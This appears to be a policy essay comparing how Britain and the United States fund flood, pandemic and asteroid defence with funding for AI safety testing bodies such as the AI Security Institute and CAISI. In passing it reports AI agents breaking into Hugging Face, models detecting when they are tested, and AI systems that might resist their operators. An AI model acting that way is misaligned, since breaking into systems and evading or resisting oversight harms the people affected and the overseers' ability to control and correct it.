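Flood defence gets through every stage. The environment department, Defra, has a permanent programme and an agency to run it, and it can tell the Treasury what the money buys. Defra's *New taskforce to boost Britain’s resilience to flooding and drought* (2026) puts the damage prevented at around £8 for every £1 spent on defences. Officials then choose between projects based on value for money and ministers' other objectives, such as protecting deprived communities, according to a ministerial statement published by the UK Parliament.

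The AI Security Institute was funded differently. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported that the institute's £240 million settlement came out of £2 billion for the AI Opportunities Action Plan, which is mainly a plan for economic growth. The science department, DSIT (2025), planned to cut the institute's funding from £66 million in 2025/26 to £60 million a year until 2029/30, and said this would maintain current operations. The four-year total came from the department's £58.5 billion research budget and made up about 0.4 per cent of it.

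The institute shared that budget with the Met Office, the UK Space Agency and Britain's payments to European research programmes, so it never competed directly with flood barriers for funding. Only the Treasury can weigh the two against each other, at the spending review, and under the *Green Book* appraisers cannot use a benefit-cost ratio to do it.

Ministers can also add money after a settlement. A budget memorandum published by the UK Parliament lists £156 million in extra funding for the satellite company Eutelsat, more than twice the AI Security Institute's budget for 2025/26. In October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for the institute. If that money is spread over the four years of the existing plan, the institute will have about £90 million a year in total.

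Britain has no rule that turns a register score into money. When officials raised the impact score for a failure of water infrastructure from 1 to 5 this year, the Treasury was not obliged to spend more on water. AI received its funding increase without having a score. Officials use the assessments to decide where to look for gaps, and the Cabinet Office says they help it target "spend-to-save" investments, so the scores may have some influence that outsiders cannot trace. Switzerland, Ireland, Norway and the Netherlands do not appear to have a formula either. President Trump's order comes closest to such a rule, since it calls for the American register to inform budget priorities, but the White House has not yet published the register.

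### How Congress decides

In the United States, agencies send their budget requests to the Office of Management and Budget, which settles the president's proposal, but Congress can ignore it. The appropriations committees in each chamber split a fixed total among 12 subcommittees, and each subcommittee writes a bill for its own group of agencies.

One appropriations bill funds both AI safety and asteroid defence, because the same subcommittee covers NASA and the Commerce Department, which includes the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests advanced models. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommends $81 billion for everything in the bill, including the FBI, the census and weather satellites. The committee describes its task as balancing "competing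 priorities" with limited resources. Pandemic preparedness is largely funded through another bill, where it competes with schools and medical research.

Circular A-4's rules for regulatory analysis do not apply to these spending decisions, because appropriations are Acts of Congress and no executive circular can require Congress to do a cost–benefit analysis before it votes. OMB has separate guidance for analysing federal programmes, which can shape what an agency requests but not what Congress gives it. A federal agency that wanted to make AI companies test their models might therefore have to value the deaths avoided, but Congress could double or abolish CAISI's budget without any such estimate.

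Dollar amounts in a bill or its accompanying committee report determine how the money is divided. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Departments of Labor, Health and Human Services, and Education* defines a programme as any item for which those documents contain a dollar amount. Agencies must send Congress an operating plan within 45 days of the bill becoming law and must justify any proposal to move money between items. A risk without its own line depends on an agency funding it under another item.

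Legal authorisation also doesn't guarantee funding. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported in June that a House committee had approved a bill to give CAISI a permanent legal basis and authorise funding for it. Authorisation only permits appropriators to provide the money, and they can still provide less or none.

### What each risk receives

The figures below cover different periods and countries, so they show orders of magnitude and no more.

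| Risk | Evidence | Public money | Main reason officials can give for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floods | Long records | UK: £1.4 billion in 2026/27; at least £10.5 billion from 2024 to 2036 | About £8 of damage prevented per £1 |
| Pandemics | Records of natural outbreaks; little on engineered ones | UK, July 2026: about £1 billion for health protection; £1.83 billion for biosecurity centres | Covid-19 |
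| Asteroid impact | Craters, telescope surveys, physics | US: NASA requested about $250 million for 2024 | A known rate of impacts and a countable set of objects |
| AI catastrophe | Argument, expert judgement, tests, early incidents | UK: £60 million a year for the AI Security Institute, plus £120 million announced in October 2026. US: up to $10 million in 2024 for CAISI's predecessor | Uncertainty about what new models can do |

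The two pandemic figures that Defence Online reported aren't yearly budgets. The £1 billion supports a strategy that runs to 2030, and the £1.83 billion will build a network of national centres. Flood defence still probably costs more each year than both together, although a severe river flood scores lower than the pandemic scenario in the register. This may be reasonable, because the score reflects how bad the event would be, and a department that can show what a flood wall saves has a better case for more funding than one that can only describe how many people might die.

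The flood programme also has identifiable beneficiaries who can lobby their MPs. The government's ten-year plan for £7.9 billion of capital spending is meant to reduce the risk to 840,000 properties, at about £9,400 per property. The owners of those properties can know that they stand to benefit, but nobody can identify which households the AI Security Institute protects.

Headline figures for AI have to be taken apart before anyone compares them with these. The Prime Minister's Office said in November that the Budget had put another £500 million behind testing frontier AI, cyber defences that use AI, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. The Treasury's list of security measures in October came to £415 million:

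- £165 million for an AI biosecurity initiative, of which £100 million is for a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats and £65 million is for disease monitoring and medical countermeasures;
- £120 million for the AI Security Institute;
- £70 million for a centre that will use AI tools to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure;
- £60 million for a "cyber shield", also run with AI agents.

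Only the institute's share is mainly for studying dangers from AI systems themselves. The other £295 million pays for using AI to defend against diseases and hackers. Much of that spending would help equally whether or not a criminal had used AI to design the disease or the attack. The closest thing to a budget for loss of control is the money for responding to incidents with AI agents, which is part of the £115 million that ministers have committed to two programmes. It may overlap with the October figures.

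Funding for AI in general is much larger. The UK government announcement *Bold bet on AI to keep UK at forefront of science* puts direct AI spending by the research funder UKRI at £1.6 billion over four years, nearly seven times the institute's original settlement. In the United States, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) reported in July that the increase would come while overall federal research funding was due to fall in 2027. The pledge equals 500 years of funding for CAISI at $10 million a year. Some of this general funding may improve safety, since better understood systems are easier to control, but ministers don't have to show that it does.

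These comparisons do not prove that AI safety is underfunded. The studies of optimal spending suggest that it is, but they depend on guesses about how much risk the money removes. A small agency may also be unable to spend a sudden increase well. The gap is harder to defend in the United States, where $10 million would not cover the salaries of a moderately large research team.

### Why asteroids won steady money

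Asteroid defence is the closest precedent for public spending to guard against a catastrophe that nobody has experienced. Its funding started small and took more than 30 years to reach its present level.

In 1980 the physicist Luis Alvarez, his son Walter, a geologist, and two colleagues proposed that an impact had wiped out the dinosaurs. Congress became interested, and by 1992 a NASA working group had designed a network of telescopes to search for threatening objects. In July 1994 fragments of the comet Shoemaker–Levy 9 hit Jupiter. They left dark scars, some about as wide as the Earth, that were visible through amateur telescopes. That month a House committee asked NASA to plan a survey. In 1998 NASA adopted a target of finding, within ten years, 90 per cent of the near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre across, and it met the target a few years late.

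In 2005 Congress set a harder target, finding 90 per cent of near-Earth objects at least 140 metres across by 2020, but did not provide the money to meet it. NASA's search budget was still only about $4 million in 2009, and the agency had found fewer than half of these objects by the deadline. Supporters of the CAISI bill could likewise win their legal mandate without getting a budget to match.

Spending on planetary defence rose to about $20 million in 2012 and $40 million in 2014. The budget had already increased fivefold before an asteroid about 20 metres across exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk in 2013, injuring more than a thousand people, most of them with broken glass. NASA set up an office for planetary defence in 2016, and in 2022 it crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid and changed its orbit, at a cost of about $325 million. Much of its recent funding has gone to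 a space telescope designed to complete the 2005 survey. The $250 million request for 2024 equals about 1 per cent of the $24.9 billion that the Senate's bill would give NASA in 2027, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*.

Scientists could calculate how often objects of each size hit the Earth, so an official could compare the expected loss with the budget, as Posner did, and see that a few million dollars a year was too little. There is no equivalent calculation for catastrophic AI risk.

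The asteroid risk also had a visible, full-scale example, an impact on another planet. AI has had several smaller events. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and in November a cyber attack on Britain's work and pensions ministry forced services offline. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reported that the prime minister believed AI had assisted that attack, and that he said November had seen more AI-assisted attacks than the previous six months combined. Such events do shift spending, but towards preventing the kind of harm people have just seen. An attack that takes a ministry offline strengthens the case for cyber defence much more than the case for research on AI systems that might resist their operators.

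AI does share one advantage with asteroid defense, a cheap first step. Searching the sky cost a few million dollars a year and testing AI models costs tens of millions, both small compared with the damage either danger could cause. But the results of asteroid searches last longer. Once astronomers have found an asteroid and measured its path, they can usually rule out a collision for the next century. They quickly ruled out a 2032 collision with 2024 YR4, for example. Each asteroid they clear permanently lowers the estimated risk. AI tests have to be repeated when a company releases a better model, and some models can detect when they are being tested.

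Astronomers had also estimated how many objects there were for the survey to find, so Congress could ask for 90 per cent of them by a set date and check the result. Nobody knows how many dangerous abilities a model might have, so nobody could check whether testers had found 90 per cent of them. A government could still give its testers a target they can count, such as examining every model above a certain size before release and publishing how many models they missed. That would measure the testers' effort, but the remaining danger would be as hard to estimate as before.

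Politics also helped asteroid detection, because no company loses money when NASA finds an asteroid. AI testing can delay a product, and the results may lead to rules that cost its developer far more than the test did. Janet Egan and her colleagues at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, noted that four technology companies alone expected to invest as much as $320 billion in AI in 2025. Several industry leaders have asked for more testing, but a budget that threatens a large industry still needs stronger support than one that does not.

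### Paying for research first

A government that cannot estimate a risk can fund research before deciding whether to fund a safeguard. Suppose a safeguard would cost £1 billion to introduce, has a one-in-ten chance of working, and would be worth £5 billion if it worked. Introducing it straight away would lose £500 million on average. If a £20 million study could establish whether the safeguard works, officials would introduce it only if it did. They would gain £4 billion one time in ten, an average of £400 million, or £380 million after paying for the study.

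Real studies seldom settle a question so neatly. In November, after three years of work, the AI Security Institute, one of the best-resourced public teams in the field, told the prime minister that it remained "highly uncertain" whether AI would outpace people's ability to control it. It added that nobody had reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. Ministers can learn from this that they cannot count on current safeguards, but not which ones to buy instead.

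Britain has already used this approach for another danger with limited evidence. Officials assessed how the collapse of ecosystems abroad could threaten national security, using scientific evidence, structured expert judgement and intelligence analysis. The Cabinet Office says the government then commissioned a three-year research programme on indicators and early warning. The funding did not depend on first estimating the probability of collapse. The AI scenarios in the unpublished departmental register could lead to a similar programme, with loss of control as a named subject instead of one topic among many at the institute.

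A research strategy can become a way to put off decisions. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (Egan, Michaels and Withers) rejects policies built only on speculative fears, but argues that waiting for full evidence would be a mistake for many AI risks because safeguards take time to develop. It calls for Congress to fund CAISI properly and for officials to plan for particular scenarios, so that a worrying result leads to action rather than another study.

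### Preparedness that works for many dangers

Governments can also fund measures that would be useful whether or not the speculative risk is real. Suppose a disease-monitoring network costs £100 million and would prevent £150 million of losses from natural outbreaks. It passes a cost–benefit test without counting any AI-related benefits, and it is worth more if AI makes engineered epidemics more likely. People can therefore agree to fund it even if their estimates of AI risk differ by a factor of 10,000.

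Much of Britain's spending already follows this logic, including the £65 million for disease monitoring and countermeasures in the October package and the national exercises. Last autumn's pandemic exercise, the largest the country has held, tested decisions about hospitals, schools and public information that an engineered disease would also require. In 2027 ministers and hundreds of officials will rehearse a response to hybrid attacks, which combine sabotage, cyber attacks and other hostile acts short of open war.

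However, this approach biases spending towards what familiar emergencies need, because officials have to justify each purchase by those emergencies. The Cabinet Office has been checking what local emergency planners can do about floods, fuel shortages, animal disease, cyber attacks, excess deaths and several other problems. All of these would matter in some AI disasters. But shutting down thousands of misbehaving AI agents would take technicians who know the systems and legal powers over the operators, and councils wouldn't acquire either to prepare for a flood or fuel shortage.

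General preparedness can reasonably make up most of a budget for AI-assisted attacks and outages, but it prevents too little to be the whole budget for AI catastrophe.

The government is providing £100 million for the new biosecurity laboratory, and OpenAI and Anthropic will contribute up to £200 million in credits for using their models. The credits let the laboratory do much more on a small budget, but they also make a public defence against AI-assisted disease dependent on two companies whose models the government needs to test impartially.

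### Keeping money in reserve

Contingency funds suit dangers that arrive suddenly but leave time to spend money on a response. The Treasury keeps a reserve for costs that departments could not have foreseen, and Congress can approve emergency money outside its normal spending limits. In practice, these funds go to needs that legislators recognise. The emergency money in the Senate's 2027 health and education bill, for example, is $1 billion to help poor households with their energy bills.

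A reserve could pay to restore hospital networks after an AI-related outage. It would come too late for a permanent loss of control unless a worrying test result, which might also trigger a pause, released the money early. Ministers would agree the sum and the test beforehand, so the testers would not have to wait for the next spending review.

Britain could do this fairly easily, because the science department had already planned to move research money between years and away from programmes that underspent. CAISI, the American testing body, has less flexibility. It would need Congress to write the condition into an appropriations bill, or it would have to apply to move money from another programme while the model was already on sale.
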